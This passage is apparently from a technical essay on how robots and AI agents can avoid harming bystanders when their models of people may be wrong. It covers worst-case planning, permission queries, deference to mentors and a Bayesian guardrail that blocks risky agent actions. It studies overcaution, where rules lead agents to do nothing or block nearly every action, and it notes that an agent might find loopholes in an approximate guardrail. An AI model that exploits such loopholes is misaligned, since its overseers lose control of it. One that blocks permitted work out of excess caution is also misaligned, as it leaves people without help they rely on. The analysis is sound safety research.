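In the workshop with one key, suppose the robot can give up a small part of its score to learn which of the three bystander models is true. Before that deduction, it would score 10, 6 or 1, the best possible under each model. The averaging robot's expected score rises from 8.55 to 9.35, so it asks only if it would give up less than 0.8 points. The maximin robot would give up as much as 1 point, because its guaranteed score rises from 0 to 1. The minimax-regret robot would give up as much as 2 points, because its largest regret falls from 2 to 0. The averaging robot has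 the least reason to ask because it's already fairly confident that nobody will come.

### Locked until the user gives permission

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, apply this view to side effects. They describe the world by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sort these into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position. It must never change locked features, such as the state of a vase that the user has told it not to break. It has no instructions about unknown features and treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

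The worst-case rule would give the same plan as a ban on all uncertain changes if the plausible set included somebody who minded each unknown change more than any reward could offset. But with the ban, the agent can ask for permission to make a change.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route dirties a carpet. The other routes require opening an inner door, and some also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The detour and the scores below are invented.

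| Route | Unknown features it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet | 10 |
| Move the first box | first box, inner door | 8 |
| Move the second box | second box, inner door | 7 |
| Walk round the boxes | inner door | 5 |
| Take a long detour | none | 0 |

Until the user answers a question, the robot takes the detour. In general, it finds the best plan that respects the locks with a linear program. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The program is:

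- maximise Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)
- for every state s′: Σ over a of x(s′, a) = γ × Σ x(s, a) × T(s, a, s′), plus 1 if s′ is the starting state
- x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

The second line makes the visits consistent with how the world works, and the third enforces the locks. Zhang and colleagues call the result a safely optimal policy. The formulation has no penalty weight, so no reward, however large, can justify changing a locked feature.

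### Choosing what to ask

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user's patience, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free. The best plan then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. Next it assumes that the carpet is locked. The new plan moves the first box and opens the inner door, so both of those are relevant too. If the first box is also locked, the second box becomes relevant, and if both boxes are locked, the robot plans to walk round them.

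The plans the algorithm finds this way are the dominating policies, each of which is best for some division of the unknown features into free and locked. The building also has a third box and another closed door, but no dominating policy changes either, so the robot never needs to ask about them. Four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, and the algorithm skips 11 because an earlier plan already covers them. In the worst case, though, the number of plans to compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

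The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. Let u(Q, F) be the score of its best safe plan after it asks about the features in Q, if F is the set of features that are really free. It then chooses its query by minimax regret:

- largest regret of Q: MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]
- best query: the Q with the smallest MR(Q)

Q′ is a rival query of the same size. For k = 2, the invented scores give these results:

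| The robot asks about | Largest regret | Features that are free in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and inner door | 3 | inner door, first box |
| Carpet and one box | 8 | inner door, first box |
| Inner door and one box | 10 | carpet |
| Both boxes | 10 | carpet |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the inner door. Regret here only compares queries by how useful their answers could be, and the locks provide all of the safety. If the robot asks about the two boxes instead, it may miss out on 10 points, but it still takes the detour and leaves the carpet clean.

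For the same reason, the robot can choose its questions by rough, fast methods without becoming less safe. A poor question leaves it with the plan it already had. But Zhang and colleagues warn that using approximate methods to compute the final plan in larger problems may not guarantee safety.

They tested their algorithm in 1,500 random 6-by-6 grids. Each grid had 10 carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty and one route free of carpets. The robot could ask one query before it moved. A greedy method, which builds a query by adding features that reduce the largest regret, did nearly as well as their algorithm when k was small. When k was close to the number of unknown features, every method did well because there was little left to choose. Their algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was largest with 10 relevant features and k = 4.

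As in other tests of minimax regret, Zhang and colleagues scored their algorithm on the quantity it minimises. They also measured average regret, assuming that each carpet had the same probability of being free. Their algorithm still beat the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

### When no safe plan is known

Without the invented detour, every route to the switch changes something unknown. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Standing still would satisfy the locks, so they add a constraint that the robot must reach its goal. The robot then asks about one feature at a time until it has a safe plan or has shown that none exists.

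The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. Suppose two routes go through the same door, and one also crosses a carpet while the other moves a box. The robot thinks that the door is free with probability 0.5 and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. If it starts with the route most likely to be allowed and asks about the feature of that route most likely to be free, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about the door first, it needs 1.7, because a locked door rules out both routes.

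The 2020 method looks for questions like the one about the door. It weighs how much each answer could help the robot find a permitted route or rule out every route. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked nearly as few questions as it would have under the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. The method needs probabilities only to reduce the number of questions, so if they are wrong, the robot asks more than necessary but still changes nothing without permission.

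Both papers assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them, which is rarely true near bystanders. In the earlier sushi restaurant example, locking the dish on the belt would give the robot a reason to stop the customer from eating, just as the starting-state baseline does. In a shared environment, locks would have to cover only the changes the robot causes.

The robot also needs a list of features to ask about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the agent's model leaves out that effect. Such an agent doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so it has to learn from the user's feedback.

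### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without the list. Their agent has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent starts with a probability for each of a possibly infinite set of world models and updates these as it learns. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world models until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
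2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. It hands over to the mentor if that value beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

This is maximin over a set of plausible models that the agent builds itself. The designer chooses β and the starting probabilities instead of listing the models.

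The safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, provided that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise it. Let w(μ) be the starting probability of the true world model μ. Let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. In slightly simplified notation:

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

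The proof relies on μ_E making the same predictions as μ until E happens, so no earlier evidence can count against μ_E. If β is high enough, μ_E therefore probably always stays among the models that the agent considers. Under μ_E, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor. Nobody has to define E or tell the agent that it is bad, which is an advantage with bystanders because their objections are hard to list.

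A strong guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a period under the mentor's control can raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. But nothing in that period distinguishes μ from μ_E, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls towards zero. These results assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. In general, no practical computer could run the agent.

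The theorem protects bystanders only from kinds of events that have not happened before. If the mentor has already splashed a pedestrian, the guarantee no longer covers splashing pedestrians. Many of the harms in earlier sections, such as keeping a key or blocking a door, are things people do to each other every day, so the guarantee may not cover them either.

Asking for permission also differs from asking someone to take over. In the carpet example, the user has to judge whether a change is acceptable. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it. Their agent asks what the mentor would do, so the mentor doesn't have to make that judgement.

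Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee from an agent that averages over possible outcomes instead of planning for the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does.

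Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L required. It also doubles the upper limit that Ebtekar and Cohen prove on how often, in expectation, the agent hands control to its mentors for safety. The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from them, and the schedule in the proof makes these handovers less frequent only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. The agent is not computable, and it blocks harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty.

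### How long the questions go on

An agent's caution is temporary only if it comes to ask questions rarely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when that is possible. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The score for each round is the probability of avoiding an irreparable error, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these scores. Small risks therefore compound. A 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds gives a 37% chance of safety overall.

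Their first result, a negative one, is that in general an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but there are enough wrong guesses to make one almost certain.

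The result becomes positive under two assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic, and advice has to carry over between similar situations. Formally, if μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

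where L is now a constant that limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable. The agent learns to predict the mentor, and asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the predicted action. As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs in which some actions can't be undone and the agent also has to earn reward. Without help the problem is hopeless, because an untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

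Questions can take a very long time to become rare. The 2025 bound for avoiding catastrophe limits the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. This limit shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With 10 dimensions, halving it takes about 4 million times as many rounds. Because it is an upper limit, an agent in an orderly environment could need far fewer questions. Like the work on mentors, these theorems are about agents in general and do not include bystanders.

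### Who answers, and when

In all this work, the robot asks its user or mentor, but the harm may fall on somebody else. A user who wants the switch turned off quickly has a reason to say that the boxes can be moved, even if they belong to a colleague. The theorems about mentors have the same gap because they compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor ignores bystanders, the agent can ignore them too and still meet the standard. If neither the robot nor the mentor can tell what a stranger wants, asking the mentor protects the stranger no better than guessing.

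*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts (2025)* reports simulations of learners that study an expert's choices, which give some indication of what bad answers can do. An expert who picked at random among the wrong actions brought no improvement, and an adversarial expert could leave the learner worse off than having no expert. A user who knows nothing about a bystander is a little like the random expert, while a user whose interests conflict with the bystander's is more like the adversarial one.

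Defenders of asking can reply that the robot should accept permission only from people entitled to give it. The user can unlock their own carpet, and the colleague's box stays locked until the colleague answers. This follows from the locking rule and probably deals with most cases that involve property, but it works less well when a change affects many people. If ten people each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%. Plaut and colleagues say that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

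Some bystanders can't answer because they are absent, asleep or unaware that the robot exists, so the robot never gets their permission. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent without a mentor, because a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. The agent can follow a baseline policy or abstain, and it abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out when acting would help. Caution towards someone who can never be asked is therefore permanent, unless the robot can learn from other people in a similar position.

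Questions also take up people's attention. The queries about side effects limit this by covering only features that could change the plan, much as Regan and Boutilier's reward queries do. In Heitzig and Potham's example, one confirmation was worth the delay, but a second was not. Asking is easiest to justify with people the robot meets repeatedly, because one answer can serve for months. In a station, the robot would have to interrupt a new person every few seconds, and the interruption might bother them more than the side effect would.

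Finally, an answer can come too late. The robot in the carpet example asks before it moves, and in the theorems the mentor responds before anything else happens, but a car about to reach a puddle has no time to consult the pedestrian. In the workshop, if any entry disturbs someone, going in to ask causes the harm the question was meant to prevent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a related problem for software agents, where an early action that can't be undone, such as deleting a record, limits every later correction.

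An agent can often avoid this by asking before its first irreversible step and doing only reversible work while it waits. This works better for an agent that tidies files than for a car in traffic. Waiting has a downside if somebody depends on the agent, such as a person who needs a robot to unlock the workshop. When every option, including waiting, might harm someone and no answer will arrive in time, the restrictions on uncertain changes rule out every option, and the agent needs another rule to choose the least bad one.

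## Whether the bounds survive when the models are wrong

When nobody can give permission in time, the agent has to rely on its bystander models, which may be wrong. Maximin guarantees a score of at least v, and minimax regret guarantees a regret of at most δ. Both guarantees hold only if the true bystander model is in the plausible set.

Suppose the designer of the workshop robot forgot about M2, the model in which someone needs the key. Keeping the key is the best action under both remaining models, M1 and M3, so both rules choose it.

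| Keeping the key | Guaranteed over M1 and M3 | Result if M2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Score | at least 1 | −10 |
| Regret | 0 | 16 |
| Harm | at most 9 | 20 |

An averaging robot with the same two models would also keep the key. The omission is therefore no reason to prefer averaging, although nobody would have relied on a guarantee from that robot.

Forgetting M2 also makes the guarantees look better. The highest floor any action can offer rises from 0 to 1, and the smallest maximum regret falls from 2 to 0. Removing a model can never lower the highest floor or raise the smallest maximum regret, so a designer who compares plausible sets by their guarantees will tend to pick one that leaves people out.

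The condition is slightly stronger than maximin needs. Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that a worst-case guarantee can hold even if the true model is outside the set, as long as the set contains a model that is at least as bad for the policy the agent chooses. For example, if the person who needs the key loses only 12 without it, M2 covers them because it assumes a loss of 20. So a designer who is unsure how much somebody minds can preserve the guarantee by overestimating the loss.

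Exaggerating harms in the models doesn't protect a regret bound. With all three models, a robot using minimax regret returns the key, and the bound on its regret is 2. Suppose someone dislikes the robot coming near the hook, and loses 4 if it returns the key but nothing if it keeps it. Keeping the key then scores 10, returning it scores 4, and the third action scores 0. The robot's score of 4 is well above its floor of −1, but its regret is 6. The models were too pessimistic about keeping the key, so they understated the regret of returning it.

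### When the truth is close to the set

Often one of the models will be nearly right. Suppose it is right about how the world responds to the agent, and its reward r differs from the true reward r* by at most e at every step. With a discount factor of γ, the errors add up to at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). The floor can fall by that much:

J(π, r*) ≥ J(π, r) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ v − e/(1 − γ)

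For regret, let g be the best policy under the true reward. The model may overrate the chosen policy π and underrate g, so the error counts twice:

J(g, r*) − J(π, r*) ≤ J(g, r) − J(π, r) + 2e/(1 − γ) ≤ δ + 2e/(1 − γ)

If e is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the floor drops by at most 2 points and the regret bound rises by at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error could lower the floor by as much as 10 points and raise the regret bound by as much as 20. A mistake about harm is multiplied by the penalty weight before it counts toward e.

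These limits assume an error of e at every step. An error about a place that the policy rarely visits costs little.

The workshop has only one step, so the factor is 1. Of the two models that remain after the omission, M3 is closer to M2. In M3, the harm of keeping the key is 9 instead of 20, an error of 11. Under the formula, the floor can fall from 1 to −10, which is exactly what happens, and the regret can be as high as 22, though the true figure is 16. So the near-miss result applies to M2, but a designer who had never thought of M2 couldn't have known that e was 11.

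Errors about how a bystander behaves can grow faster than errors about rewards. Grand-Clément shows that a score is linear in the rewards but contains products of transition probabilities, with more factors in longer tasks. An unexpected move by a person changes the situation at every later step.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it is alone in a corridor and nothing once somebody is there. Its model predicts that nobody will come, but the true chance that someone comes in and stays is 1% per step.

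| Discount factor | Loss from a reward error of 0.01 per step | Predicted score | True score | Loss from the 1% error about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 20 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the future count five times as much. The loss from the reward error then becomes five times as large, and the loss from the error about behaviour nearly 16 times as large. In general, the bound on the loss from errors about behaviour grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

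No such limit protects a person the robot hasn't detected if the robot assumes that the people it can see are the only ones there. The error is then that person's entire loss, and the robot has no estimate of its size. Adding a hypothesis that somebody may be out of sight fixes this in principle, but the designer has to think of it and specify where the person might be and what would hurt them.

### Choosing the size of the set

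The simplest way to allow for model error is to choose a margin by hand. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) lets the true environment differ from a standard model within a "robustness budget", with separate budgets for transitions and rewards. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) states explicitly that the floor holds if the true transition probabilities lie within a specified distance of the estimates. Both papers are about planning in general and don't cover effects on bystanders.

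If the designer adds a margin for an error of e in every reward, every policy's worst-case score drops by the same e/(1 − γ). The maximin agent therefore makes the same choice as before, but its guaranteed minimum score now accounts for errors in the rewards. The choice can change if the designer exempts inaction from the margin, assuming that it harms nobody, because doing nothing then becomes relatively more attractive.

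The set's size can also depend on how much the candidate models disagree. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds its set from mixtures of candidate models, so similar candidates give a small set and mild caution. This set is easy to interpret, but the candidates may be similar only because the same person thought of them all. In the workshop, keeping the key scores between 1 and 10 under any mixture of M1 and M3, so no mixture comes near −10.

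With enough data, an agent can do better than guess. Petrik and Russell compare two ways of building a set around the average of past observations. The first is a confidence region, which contains every distribution within this distance of the average:

√[ (2/n) × log(S × A × 2^S / q) ]

Here n is the number of observations of one action in one state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and q is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Petrik and Russell use a small example with three states, one action and ten observations. For 90% confidence, the formula gives a distance of about 1.05 out of a possible 2. Reducing the distance to 0.1 would take about 1,100 observations. The method needs no prior beliefs, but every observation has to come from the true probabilities. For a bystander, that means about 1,100 observations of that person, or of people who behave the same way.

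The second is a Bayesian credible set. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the possible transition probabilities, updates it with the data, and takes the smallest region around the average that contains the required probability, such as 95%. An informative prior can make this region much smaller, but the guarantee then depends on the prior. A 95% confidence region fails for at most 5% of the datasets that the agent might have collected, whatever the true transition probabilities are, whereas a 95% credible set contains the truth with 95% probability according to the agent's own beliefs, so a poor prior can make that figure wrong. If the prior rules out a kind of person, the updated distribution will too, however much data the agent collects.

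Petrik and Russell argue that both sets are larger than necessary because their guarantees cover every possible policy at once. Their algorithm covers only the policies it is likely to use. It computes a policy, adjusts the set until the guarantee holds for that policy's value function, and repeats until the policy and the set are consistent. The resulting policy is less cautious at the same stated confidence level, but that confidence still depends on the prior.

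Robots that move among people often use conformal prediction. The method measures the errors in past predictions of people's paths and chooses a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of them. The margin should cover the error for the next person just as often if that person is like the earlier ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that the margins may be invalid when conditions change. It proposes generating artificial data that resemble the new conditions and widening the margins to allow for the remaining difference.

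The robot's own behavior can change how people move. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) consider a robot that becomes more careful. People then move differently around it, and its margins no longer fit. They recalibrate the margins repeatedly and give conditions under which this process converges. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) likewise alternates between planning the robot's path and simulating how people would respond to it. An unrealistic simulation of people can therefore still make the margins wrong.

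### Sets that widen when people do something unexpected

A robot doesn't have to fix the size of its set in advance. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let a robot measure how well its model fits the person in front of it. The robot predicts each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × value of the action to the person)

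Researchers usually read β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. A high β gives narrow predictions, and as β approaches 0 the model predicts every action with equal probability. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these as it watches the person.

The update can be fast. Suppose a person has two possible steps, and one has a value 1 unit higher under the model. At β = 10, the worse step has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. At β = 0.05, it has a probability of 49%. If the person takes the worse step once, the odds shift towards low confidence by a factor of more than 10,000. Older observations gradually count for less, so the robot can regain its confidence later.

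Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, both of which came closer to the person. In another, people walked to a destination that wasn't on the robot's list. All three robots kept similar distances from the person, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded beforehand, the people couldn't react to the quadcopter.

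The planner rejected any point on a path with more than a 1% chance of collision. To save time, it used the risk at the path's most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues accept that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it. They also acknowledge that "any theoretical guarantee is tied to the model it is based on".

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) relies less on exact probabilities. The robot rules out actions whose predicted probability falls below a threshold and treats all the others as equally possible. The robot's probabilities can be badly wrong, but if it keeps every action whose true probability is above the threshold, the predicted region still contains every place the person could reach by such actions.

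In their example, the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person heads for a third goal midway between them. A robot with a standard Bayesian predictor gives too little probability to the path straight ahead and collides with the person, while the robot that uses the threshold avoids the collision. The third goal's position helps, because walking towards a point between the other two goals looks fairly likely under either. A path leading away from both would probably fall below the threshold.

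Bansal and colleagues also calculate how long a robot needs to correct a wrong belief about how a person moves. The robot starts out 90% sure that the person moves at random, when the person really walks nearly straight. It becomes 90% sure of the truth after 3.2 seconds if the person's movements are as informative as possible, and after 11.2 seconds if they are as ambiguous as possible. Until then, the robot has to guard against both kinds of behaviour.

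An extreme response to a wrong model is to return to the full worst case. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor that takes over a car's controls when a collision could become unavoidable. While another driver behaves as the model predicts, the monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under the model. When the model stops fitting, the monitor guards against anything the other car could physically do. Tian and colleagues tested it in a simulated roundabout with a distracted driver whose behaviour the model didn't describe. The cars collided in 25% of the runs when the monitor didn't check the model's fit, and in none when it did. With the check, the monitor intervened about as often as one that always guards against the worst case.

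This works because movement has a physical limit. A person can only walk so fast, and a car can only brake and turn so hard, so engineers can write down the set of possible movements. There is no such limit on what a stranger might mind, so a robot that loses confidence in its model of somebody's preferences has no equally natural worst case to fall back on.

These robots also widen their predictions only after they see something surprising. A person who will need the workshop key tomorrow may do nothing unusual today, and somebody the robot can't see gives it no evidence. Both Bansal and colleagues and Tian and colleagues assume that the robot always senses people accurately, and Fisac and colleagues tracked them with a motion-capture system.

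### The most pessimistic theory that is still credible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar safeguard for AI systems in general. A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes against a list of theories about how the world works, whose probabilities it updates as data come in. If the chance of harm under the most pessimistic credible theory is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, which could include harm to a bystander, though the paper doesn't discuss bystanders.

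To decide which theories are credible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The main result has a simple condition:

if α < q × (starting probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − q, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest estimate among the theories kept

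The true theory generates the data, so the data rarely lower its probability by much. The expected value of the reciprocal of its probability never rises, so the chance that its probability ever falls below q times its starting value is at most q. This holds even if the agent's actions influence the data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also builds its plausible set from the most probable models, but it uses the set to plan, while this guardrail only checks what another system proposes.

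A second version of the bound assumes independent observations from an unchanging world. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true value, but the result doesn't give the amount of data required.

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The machine explodes if a reward is too high, to represent a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

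With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The second version was about as cautious as the first with a low α.

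The hidden list has 1,024 possible versions, all equally likely at the start. To be 95% sure of the guarantee, α therefore has to be below about 1 in 20,000. With α that low, the guardrail starts with all 1,024 versions in its set. In one of them every feature adds to the reward, and under that version most arms look likely to explode. This is probably why a low α stopped the agent almost completely.

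Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is about 93%.

The true list was always among the 1,024, so the experiment shows the downside of including the truth but not what happens when it is left out. The paper's appendix gives an example of leaving it out, in which a coin is fair but only two theories have any starting probability. One is that the coin favours heads, and the other is that it favours tails by the same amount. The probabilities of the two theories swing back and forth forever, and each comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

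The same could happen with a bystander. Suppose a robot's noise bothers a colleague on a random half of all days, and the colleague complains each time, but the robot considers only theories of 40% and 60%. If the colleague complains on 55 of the first 100 days, a robot that began with even odds is 98% sure of the 60% theory. Later it will favor the 40% theory instead. Whatever α the designer has chosen, there will be times when only the 40% theory remains in the set, and the robot's supposed upper limit on the chance of harm is then 40%, below the true 50%.

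Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the probability concentrates on the theories that best predict the data. Those theories may not be the best at predicting harm. If the workshop robot has seen 200 quiet days, the theory that nobody ever comes will fit very well until someone needs the key.

The guardrail handles people who suffer in silence well, if one of its theories includes them. Someone who minds but never says so produces the same observations as someone who doesn't mind, so the data never change the relative odds of the two theories. An averaging agent would keep weighting them by its initial guess, but a guardrail with a low enough α would probably keep both theories and act on the pessimistic one.

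Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how overcautious the guardrail might be. They also note that computing the probabilities exactly is impractical, and that the agent might learn to find loopholes in an approximation. They leave as an open problem how to drop the requirement that a single theory on the list describes the whole world correctly.

### What a larger set can't supply

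Proposals that deal more directly with bystanders make similar assumptions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, so their worst case doesn't include people who change their habits in response to the agent. Heitzig and Potham allow for a very wide range of goals but take as given a single model of how people with each goal behave, so the calculation can still be wrong if that model is wrong.

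The maximin and minimax-regret guarantees hold even when the probabilities assigned to the listed models are wrong, and a known margin can cover small mistakes about how much somebody minds. The guarantees don't cover an omitted person or kind of harm, because they apply only to the listed models. Rigter and colleagues' best planner lost its lead when they tested it on models it hadn't planned for, even though those models came from the same medical problem. A real bystander could differ from the listed models by much more.

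A designer might try to cover omissions with a catch-all model, in which somebody unknown loses L points if the robot enters the workshop at all. Suppose the robot's list has M1, M3 and this catch-all, but not M2. Under maximin, the robot keeps the key if L is below 10 and does nothing if L is above 10. Under minimax regret, the same switch happens at 20. Neither rule makes the robot return the key for any value of L, because the catch-all loss is the same whether the robot keeps the key or returns it. The robot has a reason to return the key only if its list includes a model of someone who needs it.

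## Whether worst-case penalties lead to doing nothing

Adding a model to the set never strengthens the guarantees of maximin and minimax regret, though a designer who has seen how much an omitted bystander can lose will want to add more. A policy's scores and regrets under the old models stay the same, so a new model can only lower its lowest score or raise its largest regret. An unlikely model can do this as much as a likely one.

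If doing nothing scores 0 under every model, the maximin robot stays idle when every other policy scores below 0 under at least one model. Different bystanders can rule out different policies. In the workshop, the person who needs the key (M2) rules out keeping it, and the person disturbed by any entry (M3) rules out returning it. A large set of models will often rule out every policy except doing nothing. If each added model independently has a 5% chance of scoring a given policy below 0, the policy has about an 8% chance of scoring at least 0 under all of 50 added models, and about a 0.6% chance under all of 100.

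A bystander's loss has to be larger to stop a minimax-regret robot than to stop a maximin robot. The largest regret of doing nothing is the best score that any policy achieves under any model, which is 10 points in the workshop. Returning the key earns 8 points, so the maximin robot won't return it if a bystander would lose more than 8. The minimax-regret robot will still return it unless the bystander would lose more than 18.

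### Two more people in the workshop

We can now add two models. Under M4, someone loses 100 points if the robot moves at all, perhaps because the vibration ruins an experiment next door. Under M5, someone loses 100 points if the robot does nothing, perhaps because they are locked in the workshop and can leave only when the robot opens the door.

| Action | Lowest score, M1–M3 | Lowest score, M1–M4 | Lowest score, M1–M5 | Largest regret, M1–M3 | Largest regret, M1–M4 | Largest regret, M1–M5 |
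|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | −10 | −90 | −90 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| B: return the key | −1 | −92 | −92 | 2 | 92 | 92 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 | −100 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

With M4 in the set, the robot does nothing under both rules. The maximin robot was already idle, but the minimax-regret robot returned the key before M4 was added. The main argument for minimax regret was that it counts the work an idle robot gives up. That work is worth at most 10 points here, while going in could lead to a regret of 90 or more, so minimax regret can still lead to inaction when the set is badly chosen.

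When M5 is added, both rules switch to keeping the key. The two extreme models now determine all the worst cases, and the robot prefers keeping the key to returning it because of 2 points of task reward. A person who needs the key loses 20 instead of 2, but this difference doesn't affect the choice. Randomising doesn't help this person much, because neither rule's best mixture ever returns the key. Under maximin, the best mixture keeps the key half the time and does nothing the other half, which raises the lowest expected score from −90 to −45.

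The limit on harm also becomes looser. For a job worth 10 points, the limit was 10 only because doing nothing was harmless under every model. With a floor of −90, the same formula allows up to 100 points of harm.

If M5 joins the original three models without M4, both rules return the key. Maximin would do so as long as an idle robot cost the person more than 1 point. So doing nothing is safe only if nobody in the set depends on the robot. If a designer lists everyone the robot might annoy but forgets the people who rely on it, that omission causes the idleness.

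### Doing nothing as the baseline

M5 affects the choice only if the penalty can count harm from inaction. With inaction as the baseline, doing nothing has a penalty of zero under every model. Opening the door for the person locked inside then counts as a benefit, and a penalty for harm gives no credit for benefits. The scores under M5 become 10, 8 and 0, the same as if nobody came, and the robot with all five models stays out.

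The table above instead compares each action with the one that would be best for the bystander. That baseline has a different fault. It penalises the robot for every favour it doesn't do. If somebody would gain 100 points from having the robot carry their boxes all day, any other use of the day counts as a harm of 100, though few people would call that harm.

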